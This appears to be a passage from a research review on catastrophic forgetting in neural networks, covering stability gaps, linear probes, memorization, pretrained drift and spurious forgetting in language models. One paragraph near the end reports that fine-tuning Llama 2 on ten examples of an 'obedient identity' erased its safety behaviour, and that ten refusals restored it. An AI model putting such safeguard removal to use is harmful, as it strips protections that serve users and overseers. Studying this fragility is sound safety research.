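The gradient account suggests one explanation. The replay gradient is near zero only if the network has fitted its old data, and one pass over a hard collection such as CIFAR-100 leaves much of that data unfitted, so replay has a substantial gradient from the first step. The weight given to new data in the loss may also matter. Hess and colleagues set it to $1/n$ on the $n$th task, whereas De Lange and colleagues used a fixed weight chosen by final accuracy, which was 0.7 in their main Split CIFAR-10 runs. The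 studies also differ in batch size and in the number of classes per task, so we can't tell which difference was decisive.

In single-pass training, under-learning may produce a low minimum accuracy that looks like a severe stability gap. With full replay on Split MiniImageNet, the average minimum was 9.1% and the final average was 27.9%, but Hess and colleagues saw no sharp drop in the accuracy curves. The network had probably learned each task poorly in its one pass and improved on it later through replay.

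### Easing into the new data

If the first steps do the damage because the new loss arrives at full strength, introducing it gradually should help. This is the idea behind loss smoothing, which Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, published in July 2026. Training starts on the old loss and moves to the new one over $\tau$ steps:

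$$L_k = (1-\alpha_k)\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha_k\,L_{\text{new}}, \qquad \alpha_k = \min(k/\tau,\,1)$$

For replay, the same idea is applied to individual images. Each new image's weight rises from zero, then moves gradually to the level for stored images once the image is in the buffer.

In the model with two weights, suppose the old input keeps its full weight while the weight of the new input rises from 0 to 1 over 20 steps. The old output then falls to 0.83 instead of 0.68, and the old loss peaks at 0.014 instead of 0.051. However, the model learns the new input more slowly. After ten steps, its output for the new input is still 0.43, compared with 0.14 without the ramp.

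Patil and colleagues found that on Split CIFAR-10, the drop after each task switch was substantially smaller when the switch was smoothed than when it was abrupt. They present the result as a graph and do not state the number of passes over the data or whether the tasks shared an output layer, so it is weak evidence about online learning in particular.

Other experiments in the paper suggest why smoothing works. In one, a small network learned 100 versions of CIFAR-10 in turn, with about 100 passes over each and the same ten outputs throughout, and the aim was only to learn the current version well. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of each version helped about as much as loss smoothing when the versions differed in pixel order, but had little effect when they differed in labels. Smaller early steps can therefore explain the benefit in some cases, but in others the old data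 matter too.

The largest test trained a vision transformer, already pretrained on ImageNet, for 60 passes on one type of image at a time from DomainNet, a collection that includes sketches, paintings and photographs. ImageNet and DomainNet had separate output layers, and the program had access to the full ImageNet training set. The table compares smoothing with constant-weight replay over the same share of training. Values are percentages.

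| Method | Share of training with ImageNet data | DomainNet accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | 0 | 75.9 | 14.0 |
| Constant replay | 10 | 76.0 | 68.2 |
| Loss smoothing | 10 | 76.2 | 68.3 |
| Constant replay | 100 | 76.2 | 83.9 |
| Loss smoothing | 100 | 76.4 | 83.9 |

Nearly all the protection of the old task came from having its data available. Smoothing preserved no more accuracy on the old task than constant replay did, and it improved accuracy on the new images by about 0.2 points. These accuracies were measured at the end of training, so they would not show whether smoothing made the temporary drop smaller. Smoothing is also difficult to apply to a stream because someone must decide when a change has begun and how long the ramp should last.

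Other recent methods change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most of the experiments above used momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues argue that momentum makes the weights overshoot after an abrupt switch. Their optimiser temporarily scales up the network's weights when errors are large. They report smaller gaps than with momentum or Adam, a widely used optimiser, in domain- and class-incremental learning with all the old data available. *STABLE* (2026), another optimiser, strengthens a pull towards earlier weights after each task switch. Replacing Adam with it substantially improved retention when fine-tuning pretrained models.

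In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) reported that the gap also occurs beyond classifiers, in agents that learn from rewards. The agents' performance on earlier tasks dropped substantially when a new task began and then recovered partly or completely.

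## Is the earlier knowledge erased, or can the output layer no longer read it?

Both happen. After a network trains on new tasks, its representation usually still separates the old classes much better than its output layer does, so fitting a new output layer recovers a good part of the lost accuracy. But most of the recovered accuracy comes from general features that the network could also have learned from other tasks, and the features it could learn only from the old task are largely gone.

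### The linear probe

Researchers look for surviving knowledge with a new linear classifier called a linear probe. They freeze every layer below the output layer, pass the old task's training images through these layers, and train the probe to predict the correct labels from the resulting representations. They then test the probe on held-out images from the same task.

Write $\text{LP}_{i,j}$ for the probe's accuracy on task $j$ after the network has trained on task $i$. The loss in the representation by the end of $T$ tasks is

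$$\text{LP}_{j,j} - \text{LP}_{T,j}$$

This measure applies the ordinary forgetting formula to the accuracy of a probe instead of the output layer. When the cats and dogs changed places in the earlier example, output accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, but a probe would have scored 100% before and after. When the two clouds of images moved to within 0.4 of each other, even the best probe's accuracy would have fallen to about 84%.

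### Small losses under plain fine-tuning

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) used this test in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* to argue that forgetting is less catastrophic than it looks. They mostly studied plain fine-tuning, which trains on each new task without protecting the old ones. Every task had its own output layer, and in the main experiments the networks made many passes over each task.

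Some of their sequences began with ImageNet and continued with much smaller collections of indoor scenes, birds and flowers. In one test, training on 200 species of birds lowered a network's ImageNet accuracy from 71.6% to 50.9%, but a probe on its representation reached 64.5%. When the second task was indoor scenes, output accuracy fell to 53.6% and the probe reached 66.4%. In both cases, Learning without Forgetting raised output accuracy by about 12 points over plain fine-tuning, but probe accuracy by less than 3. Most of its benefit therefore came from keeping the output layer matched to the representation.

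The gap was wider on Split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks and 50 passes over each. The table shows the networks' accuracy (%) on the first task after they had trained on all ten. Right after learning that task, they scored about 82% on it.

| Training method | Output layer | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 stored images per class | 52.1 | 74.2 |
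| Replay, 20 stored images per class | 61.3 | 76.0 |

The methods differ by 40 points in output accuracy but by only 11 in probe accuracy. Making the fine-tuned network four times as wide raised its probe accuracy to 70.5% but left its output accuracy at 21.2%.

Davari and colleagues also fine-tuned with a contrastive loss, which compares representations directly. ER-AML uses this kind of loss too, but they applied it only to images from the current task. Probe accuracy on the first task ended at 70.4%, about the same as with Learning without Forgetting. It dropped at first and then held steady or rose. On a stream of 200 tasks with five classes each, it eventually exceeded the probe accuracy of replay with five stored images per class.

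A representation like this can be used again with only a few images. Davari and colleagues built a nearest-mean classifier from five random images per class, collected only after the ten tasks. It scored 48.0% on the first task, not far below the 52.1% scored by the network that had replayed five images per class throughout.

They also returned to the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment from *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. In a ResNet, the similarity score between the final block's activations before and after the second task was only 0.22 out of 1. But the accuracy of the probe on that block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, and probes on the two lowest blocks improved by about a point.

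### How much had the network gained in the first place?

A probe can do well on a task before the network has ever trained on it, because features from other tasks are useful too. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argued that an absolute loss is misleading for this reason. They divide the loss by what the network had gained from the task:

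$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{later}}}{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the accuracies on a task just before and just after the network trains on it, and $a_{\text{later}}$ is the accuracy after it has trained on more tasks. All three come from either the output layer or a probe. A value of 0 means the network has kept the whole gain, and 1 means it has lost all of it.

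Suppose a task has five classes. Output accuracy is 20% before training on the task, 90% just after, and 20% again a few tasks later. Probe accuracy at the same three points is 70%, 88% and 71%. Output accuracy loses all 70 points it gained from the task, and probe accuracy loses 17 of the 18 it gained. Relative forgetting is therefore 1 for the output layer and 17/18, or 0.94, for the probe, even though the probe lost far fewer points.

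Hess and colleagues measured forgetting in both the representation and the output on Split MiniImageNet. They trained a ResNet on 19 tasks of five classes each, with 50 passes over each task and separate output layers, and held back a twentieth task. For most tasks, relative forgetting was about as high in the representation as at the output, and both soon approached 1.

The earliest tasks were an exception, especially the first, for which the forgetting measured by the probe levelled off after one or two more tasks. A network that starts from random weights learns its most general features during the first task, and later tasks need those features too. This matters to the dispute because most of Davari and colleagues' figures are for the first task. They saw similar curves for three later tasks on Split CIFAR-100, but only in absolute terms.

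### A network that never saw the task

Relative forgetting has a weakness of its own. Later tasks can improve the features that an old task uses, so a good probe score at the end does not show that anything from the original training survived. Hess and colleagues therefore trained a second network on the same sequence with task $j$ left out, and compared the two:

$$\text{EXC}_{i,j} = \text{LP}_{i,j}^{\text{with } j} - \text{LP}_{i,j}^{\text{without } j}$$

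The probes for both networks use task $j$'s labelled images, so any difference must come from having trained the network itself on that task.

For the first nine tasks, the advantage was 12 to 23 points just after training and 0.1 to 2.3 points at the end of the sequence. For the first task, it fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. All nine final differences were above zero, which suggests that a small advantage remained, but Hess and colleagues consider the errors too large for a firm conclusion.

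The result also held for contrastive training. With the supervised contrastive loss, and with a method that learns without labels, the advantage from training on any single task was small at first and nearly zero by the end. The steady probe accuracy that Davari and colleagues saw may therefore reflect features that the model can learn from any of the tasks.

The test is also stricter than Anthes and colleagues' comparison of output layers refitted before and after training on a task, because some of the improvement they saw could have come from later tasks.

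The two sets of results are compatible. Davari and colleagues found that the old classes remain fairly easy to separate, and Hess and colleagues found that a network never trained on that task would separate them almost as well. Features such as edges and textures either persist or are relearned with each new task. The exclusion test does not distinguish between these possibilities, since both would leave the two networks equal. Later tasks neither preserve nor relearn the features that distinguish one task's particular classes in this way.

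Which finding matters more depends on the purpose. An engineer who still has the old labelled data can refit the output layer and use any helpful features, wherever they came from. But if a learner is supposed to build up knowledge from each task, it is worrying that training on a task makes almost no difference in the end.

### What forgetting costs on new tasks

The lost features could still be unimportant if they helped only with the task on which the network learned them. To test this, Hess and colleagues built an ensemble that cannot forget. It stores a copy of the network after every task, concatenates the copies' representations, and fits a probe to the result. The copies come from ordinary fine-tuning, so the ensemble has learned exactly what the fine-tuned network learned at each stage.

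Further training after the first task improved the ensemble's accuracy on the held-out task by 27.4% and the fine-tuned network's by 9.3%. These must be relative improvements, because the two ended only 11.6 points apart. The ensemble's longer vector does not explain the difference, since the ensemble stayed well ahead when its representation was compressed to the original size.

The table compares other methods on the same stream. The last column gives the percentage-point gain over an untrained network on the unseen task.

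| Method | Probe accuracy just after each task (%) | Gain on the unseen task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Replay, 20 stored images per class | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 82.1 | 30.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |
| Ensemble | 86.4 | 36.5 |

PackNet reserves part of the network's weights for each task, so it forgets nothing, but it gained the least, probably because features learned in isolation are less useful for other tasks. Replay with a small buffer reduced forgetting but also learned each task less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Learning without Forgetting did best of the practical methods, and the exclusion test showed that this method kept some task-specific information.

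### Evidence from a single pass

In online learning, the network may never have learned the old task well enough to forget much. Soutif–Cormerais, Carta and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, tested class-incremental streams of 20 tasks with one shared output layer. Each batch of ten images arrived once, but the network trained on it three times for Split CIFAR-100 and nine times for Split TinyImageNet before moving on, each time alongside a different sample from the buffer. The buffer held 2,000 images for Split CIFAR-100 and 4,000 for Split TinyImageNet. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

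| Training | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe | TinyImageNet, output | TinyImageNet, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, classes in sequence | 28.2 | 44.9 | 21.2 | 35.6 |
| Replay, shuffled stream | 35.3 | 45.8 | 26.5 | 34.3 |
| A-GEM, classes in sequence | 3.1 | 18.7 | 2.6 | 23.3 |

With replay, the order of the classes barely changed the probe's accuracy but lowered the output layer's by 5 to 7 points. Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues conclude that learning a good classifier is one of the main problems in online learning. The result depends on replay, however, because A-GEM, which uses stored images only to correct the direction of each gradient step, ended with much poorer representations.

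The gap between the probe and the output layer also overstates the damage from the changing stream. On CIFAR-100, the probe beat the output layer by 16.7 points when classes came in sequence and by 10.5 points when the stream was shuffled, so only about 6 points are specific to the order of the data. The probe trains on all the images in the stream, while the network had only a few steps on each.

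A representation learned from a changing stream can match one learned from a shuffled stream and still retain little, because brief training leaves both weak. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tested for forgetting by taking the classes seen up to some point and comparing the network's accuracy on them then and later. Keeping the set of classes fixed prevents the test from getting harder as new classes arrive. Accuracy usually improved as the network learned later tasks, which they attribute to underfitting on the earlier ones.

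Davari and colleagues' experiment shows how misleading a probe can be in online learning. They trained a network on ten Split CIFAR-100 tasks, with a separate output layer for each. With plain fine-tuning, the network scored only 18.6% on the first task just after training on it, where guessing would give 10%. By the end of the last task, its score on the first had fallen to 12.2%, but a probe scored 39.8%. That is about twice as high as the network ever scored on that task, so the probe can't be measuring only knowledge that the network once used and lost access to. Some of the probe's score comes from what the network learned on later tasks, and some from the extra training the probe receives.

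### Small buffers protect the features first

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found a similar difference in networks trained to convergence. They varied the number of stored images in task-, domain- and class-incremental tests. Small buffers prevented most of the loss in probe accuracy, but preserving the output layer's accuracy took far larger ones. The gap between the two closed only when the network replayed nearly all the earlier data, though it was much smaller when each task had its own output layer.

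They attribute the gap to how closely the network fits its training images. Late in training, the representations of a class's training images, including the stored ones, shrink towards a single point. Many different boundaries then classify the stored images perfectly, but most of them cut through the wider region where the rest of the old class lies. The two classes may still be separable, but the stored images no longer show where the boundary should go.

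To measure how separable two classes are, they compare the distance between the class averages with the spread around them:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a class's average representation and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is its total variance. For the cats and dogs, this ratio fell from 12.5 to 1 as the clouds moved together.

Without replay, the averages of old classes soon had almost no component in the directions the network was using for its current classes. In this respect they looked just like classes the network had not yet been trained on, which fits the exclusion test. The differences that still separate old classes lie in unused directions. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, weight decay shrinks these differences by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, for step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$.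 With $\eta$ = 0.01 and $\lambda$ = 0.0005, halving them takes about 139,000 steps. A single pass over CIFAR-100 in batches of ten takes 5,000 steps, so this fading would hardly matter there.

Lanzillotta and colleagues' finding about small buffers could be consistent with the apparently conflicting result from Hess and colleagues, who stored 20 images per class and found almost no lasting advantage from having trained on a task. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured the absolute loss in probe accuracy, which a small buffer could keep low by preserving shared features while the task-specific ones disappear.

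### Hidden knowledge or relearned features?

Recent papers again argue that the knowledge is still there. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained a ResNet on the ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100 without replay or any other protection. Output accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to exactly zero, but probe accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%, and a newly trained output layer reached 41.5%. They conclude that forgetting occurs mainly because the final layer can no longer access the knowledge.

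They do not state how many passes the network made or whether the tasks shared an output layer. A score of exactly zero suggests a shared layer, since guessing among the task's own ten classes would give about 10%. If so, recency bias alone could explain the collapse.

The larger problem is that Trivedi and Melwani had no comparison network that skipped the first task. Their measurements suggest that such a network would have done well on that task. Probes on the two lowest stages of the network improved from about 64% to 66% during the later tasks, so later training supplied features that helped with the first task. Retraining the output layer has the same limitation, because the retrained layer is itself a linear probe.

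In the same study, the average angle between the main directions in which the representations varied before and after the later tasks was 79°, close to a right angle. The old information may have rotated into new directions, or new features may have replaced it, and a probe would succeed in either case.

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) looked for individual features instead. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to the representation just after each task, then passed the same images through the network after later tasks. Many features that had been active no longer appeared. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the new representation back to the old one, a large share of the missing features returned. Recovery became somewhat weaker as more tasks arrived. The tasks had separate output layers, and Filus and colleagues do not describe the training as single-pass.

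This shows that the later representation contains enough information to reconstruct many old features. As with a probe, though, fitting the map requires the old task's data, and the map can build an old feature from ones the network learned elsewhere.

Another limit of probes is that they need labelled examples of the old task, which a learner on a stream has usually discarded. The learner may therefore be unable to recover the old knowledge even when a probe scores well. A low score does not prove that the information is gone, because a linear probe cannot separate classes that need a curved boundary, and a probe on the final representation misses what earlier layers still hold.

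### Examples the network has to memorize

Some knowledge is so specific that no other task could teach it. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, studied this with a score for each training image $i$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training set}) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

A typical photograph scores near zero because the network classifies it correctly whether or not the photograph was in its training data. An unusual or mislabelled one may score close to 1. The estimates come from 250 networks, each trained on a random half of the data.

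In class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, a network with a replay buffer of 500 images made many passes over each task. It classified nearly all images with scores above 0.25 correctly at first, but its accuracy on them dropped sharply within two further tasks. Their accuracy stayed high when the network could replay everything.

Kozal and colleagues also repeated Hess and colleagues' probe experiment and likewise found that probe accuracy on a task soon fell back to its level before the network trained on that task. But probes fitted to representations from other tasks still classified many of the "memorized" images correctly. Kozal and colleagues therefore warn that scores from ordinary training may not identify what a network memorizes when tasks arrive in sequence. The probe also trains on those images, so it could be memorizing some of them itself.

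The scores can help decide which images to store. Computing them exactly would be too slow, so Kozal and colleagues instead used the point in training after which the network always classified an image correctly. With 500 stored images, keeping the ones learned earliest gave a final accuracy of 25.9%, against 22.1% for a random choice and 17.3% for the ones learned last. A small buffer therefore works better with typical images, which represent many others. Hard images became more useful as the buffer grew.

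### Features that separate training never produces

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* that some features emerge only when a network trains on different data together, which they call the co-observation effect. Even a network that retained everything it learned might therefore lack these features if it trained on the data separately.

Two tasks on handwritten digits illustrate this. The first is to classify clean images as odd or even, and the second is to classify noisy images as small (0 to 4) or large (5 to 9). The test uses a probe to classify noisy images as odd or even. An ensemble of the copies saved after each task did better than the network trained on the tasks in turn, but a network trained on both tasks together did better still. When trained on the tasks separately, the network learned to cope with noise only for telling small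 digits from large ones.

They divided each collection of photographs into four random chunks with the same mix of classes and made about 90 to 100 passes over each chunk. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a probe trained on all the data. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One chunk at a time | 64.6 | 78.3 |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 70.4 | 80.6 |
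| All chunks so far, at each stage | 74.3 | 82.8 |
| All data from the start | 75.2 | 83.7 |

The ensemble recovers the roughly 6 points lost to forgetting on CIFAR-100. It still falls 4 points short of the network that could revisit earlier chunks, a gap that Hess, Jha and colleagues attribute to co-observation. An ensemble of copies trained with Learning without Forgetting did no better, which suggests that forgetting in the saved copies doesn't explain the gap.

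The effect could be larger when the classes arrive in sequence. If cats and dogs never appear in the same task, training does not favor features that tell them apart. The experiments with random chunks did not test this, but Hess, Jha and colleagues cite earlier class-incremental studies that found that such features were lacking.

Replay mixes old and new data in the same batches, so it can do more than prevent forgetting. On ImageNet-100, replay did worse than the ensemble when it stored 3% of the old images and matched it at about 15%. Storing about 30% closed a third of the gap between the ensemble and the network that revisited everything. Online experiments usually store only a few per cent of the stream, so their buffers may be too small to provide much of this benefit.

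## Do large pretrained models still forget?

Large pretrained models still forget, though usually much less than networks that start from random weights. Pretraining gives a network general features that suit many tasks, so learning a new task interferes less with old ones. But the representation still drifts if training keeps updating it, and a language model can lose most of its accuracy on an old task within 150 training steps. Freezing the representation stops the drift, but the frozen features may not suit new data.

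Of the main experiments on pretrained and fixed representations, only a comparison with random features uses a single-pass stream of changing data. The others make several passes over each task or train on one new task.

### Scale and pretraining

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) measures forgetting in networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images, and then fine-tuned on two CIFAR-10 tasks, one after the other. Each task had five classes and its own output layer, and fine-tuning took about ten passes over the data. A vision transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first task, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. In earlier work on such tasks, a ResNet had lost nearly 40 points without protection against forgetting and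 5 with replay.

Larger models forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Large ResNets trained from scratch forgot about as much as small ones. The larger ResNets were deeper rather than wider, and Mirzadeh and colleagues had also found no benefit from depth. Higher accuracy on the first task does not explain the advantage of pretraining. Ramasesh and colleagues stopped fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet early, so that it was no more accurate on the first task than one trained from scratch, and it still forgot less.

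They suggest that pretrained networks forget less because their representations of different classes are closer to perpendicular. The overlap between classes from different tasks, where 0 means perpendicular, averaged 0.907 in a large ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained one. Lower overlap should reduce interference at the output layer, but 0.466 is still well above zero, so pretraining only weakens this cause of forgetting. The tests also provide little evidence about recency bias, because most used separate output layers and the one with a shared layer kept the same classes throughout.

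The benefit of size depended on the new data. In Ramasesh and colleagues' fitted curves, doubling a transformer's size roughly halves its error on flowers but cuts its error on house numbers, which have little in common with the ImageNet-21k classes, by only about a fifth.

Longer pretraining also reduced forgetting in these image networks. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which longer pretraining instead increased forgetting in language models. One explanation is that the more closely a model of fixed size fits its pretraining data, the more of that fit it must lose to fit anything else. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning partly prevent this forgetting, so limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

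### Pretrained representations still drift

Many recent methods leave most of a pretrained network's weights unchanged and train only small added modules or extra inputs called prompts. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the first task's classes while such networks learned the remaining tasks of class-incremental Split CIFAR-100. The networks had each task's full data, so this was not online learning.

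Yi and colleagues measured drift with the Procrustes distance, the change that remains after a Procrustes alignment. The distance passed 0.1, their limit for roughly linear drift, at the second task and rose to between 0.35 and 0.40. A class that changes shape this much may no longer cluster around a single mean, which weakens nearest-mean classifiers. They therefore keep several points per class and move each one to follow the drift of a stored example.

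Drift is also uneven across domains. In *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning*, Kong, Oh and Shin (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, on one DomainNet domain after another. The six domains are clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches, and all contain the same 345 classes. The model lost much more accuracy on some domains than on others, and the training order alone did not explain the difference.

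They then designed a method that measures drift separately for each class in each domain. For these experiments they froze DINOv2 and trained a small encoder on top of it, for up to ten passes over each domain. A shared set of class averages took the place of an output layer. The method stores two average feature vectors for each class $c$ in each past domain $s$, but no images. Before each new domain, it also records an anchor for every class. The drift $\delta_{s,c}$ is the cosine distance between the anchor and what the current encoder and a small prediction network produce from one of the stored vectors. Training adds the penalty

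$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,c}\omega_{s,c}\,\delta_{s,c}, \qquad \omega_{s,c}\propto(\delta_{s,c}+\epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of stored class-domain pairs and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. With $\gamma = 0$, every pair gets the same protection. With $\gamma = 2$, the pairs that have drifted most get much more. The method also gives heavily drifted domains less influence on the class averages.

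Forgetting on DomainNet was 4.1 percentage points with the full method and 14.5 without the penalty. The benefit of the weighting itself depended on the strength of the penalty. The table gives forgetting in percentage points.

| Penalty strength | Equal weights ($\gamma = 0$) | Weighted by drift ($\gamma = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| 30 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 300 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

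Weighting by drift thus made a clear difference only at the strongest setting, which is the one Kong and colleagues adopted.

A rival method, DUCT, adapts the pretrained network itself. On DomainNet it forgot about as little and was more accurate, at 66.4% against 61.8%. But on a benchmark for detecting fake images, it lost 39.0 points to forgetting, against 6.7 for the other method. Adapting the representation can therefore help on one stream and cause severe forgetting on another.

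### Random features against learned ones

A frozen representation rules out both readout misalignment and feature forgetting, and a classifier based on running class averages avoids recency bias.

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, showed how little such a representation needs to offer to beat networks trained online. Their method, RanDumb, draws random vectors $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_D$ once and turns an image's pixels $x$ into the features

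$$\phi(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\cos(\omega_1\cdot x),\,\sin(\omega_1\cdot x),\,\dots,\,\cos(\omega_D\cdot x),\,\sin(\omega_D\cdot x)\right]$$

It then picks the class with the nearest average $\mu_c$, using a distance that allows for correlations between features:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\min_c\ (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}S^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $S$ is the covariance matrix of the features, with a small adjustment for stability. The program uses each image once to update the averages and the matrix, then discards the image. The order in which the classes arrive does not affect the final classifier.

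The comparison used real single-pass streams in which classes arrived one at a time, and the model had to distinguish each new class from all earlier ones. PEC was the best earlier method overall. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Stored images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 500 | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| PEC | 0 | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
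| RanDumb | 0 | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Network, one shuffled pass | All | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with one pass over shuffled data beat the random features by nearly 19 points. One pass is therefore enough to learn useful features when the data is shuffled, but the networks trained on the changing stream gained little or nothing from learning their features.

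Part of RanDumb's success comes from its classifier. Without the correction for correlations, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 12.0%. It scored 19.0% with the correction but raw pixels in place of random features, still more than plain replay. A better classifier might therefore have improved the trained networks' scores too. RanDumb also needs a lot of memory, because its 25,000 features give a covariance matrix with more than 300 million distinct entries, about twice the number of pixel values in the CIFAR-100 training set.

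Newer online methods outperform random features if they can store enough images. On single-pass CIFAR-100, PDFK, a 2026 method from Zhou and colleagues, beat the 28.6% that RanDumb reached with random features once it could store 500 images, while plain replay fell short even with 1,000. The comparison is rough because the streams divide the classes differently, but it suggests that training features continually can now be worthwhile, given a good method and a few hundred stored images.

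### What freezing gives up

Prabhu and colleagues also replaced the random features with a frozen vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They trained only the classifier on top, in a single pass, while rival methods could train on each class repeatedly. The frozen network matched or beat most methods that kept training the network or its prompts. SLCA, which fine-tunes the network, tied with the frozen network at 86.8% on CIFAR-100 but scored 54.2% on ImageNet-R, where the frozen network scored 64.9%.

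The test was difficult for the competing methods because, after the first two classes, each task contained only one class. Prabhu and colleagues suspect that prompts learned from so few classes do not generalise to later ones.

The cost of freezing becomes clearer in a comparison with joint training on all the classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Frozen network | Joint training | Gap |
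|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.5 | 91.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.8 | 93.8 | 7.0 |
| Car models | 67.1 | 86.9 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 64.9 | 86.6 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | 42.2 | 70.8 | 28.6 |

The gap is small for animals and everyday objects, which are common in the pretraining data, and much larger for unusual images and fine distinctions between cars. The simple classifier may cause some of the gap. But if the stream moves away from the pretraining data, more examples can only refine the class averages, because the frozen network cannot learn features it lacks.

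### Lost knowledge or lost task alignment?

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that fails on old questions has lost the facts or only the ability to use them. Its dataset described 200,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university. A model with random initial weights trained first on statements about 100,000 of them, then on answering questions about the same people, and finally on answering questions about 20,000 new people. Each stage made many passes over its data.

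Within 150 steps of the final stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this with the model from the end of the final stage, it scored 96%. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts. This is stronger evidence than a linear probe gives, because the model could not have learned an invented person's birthday from any other task.

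Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task. It resembles readout misalignment, but they trace it mainly to changes in the model's lowest layers, including the one that turns tokens into vectors. The table shows percentage accuracy after the final stage.

| Training method | Old questions | New questions |
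|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Lower layers frozen | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay, 20% of old questions | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay, 50% of old questions | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing the lower layers helped without any old data, though much less than replay did. On a sequence of eight varied language tasks, freezing six layers raised the average score from 47.4 to 51.9. But freezing hurt performance when models needed to learn new facts. In a test of editing a model's factual knowledge, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%.

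The model learned the facts that survived in the main experiment during the long first stage. The old task taught it only how to answer questions about them, so we can't conclude that facts first learned in a brief later task would survive as well.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar collapse in the safety training of the chat model Llama 2. Training on ten examples that gave the model a new, obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, since ten refusals might be enough to teach a model to refuse again. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that task alignment usually covers only the first few tokens of an answer, which would explain why it is so easily lost and restored.

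### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce answers prepared in advance. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two using Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights. Each model trained on a single new task (mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use) for one or two passes over the data, rather than on a changing stream. Shenfeld and colleagues then tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks.

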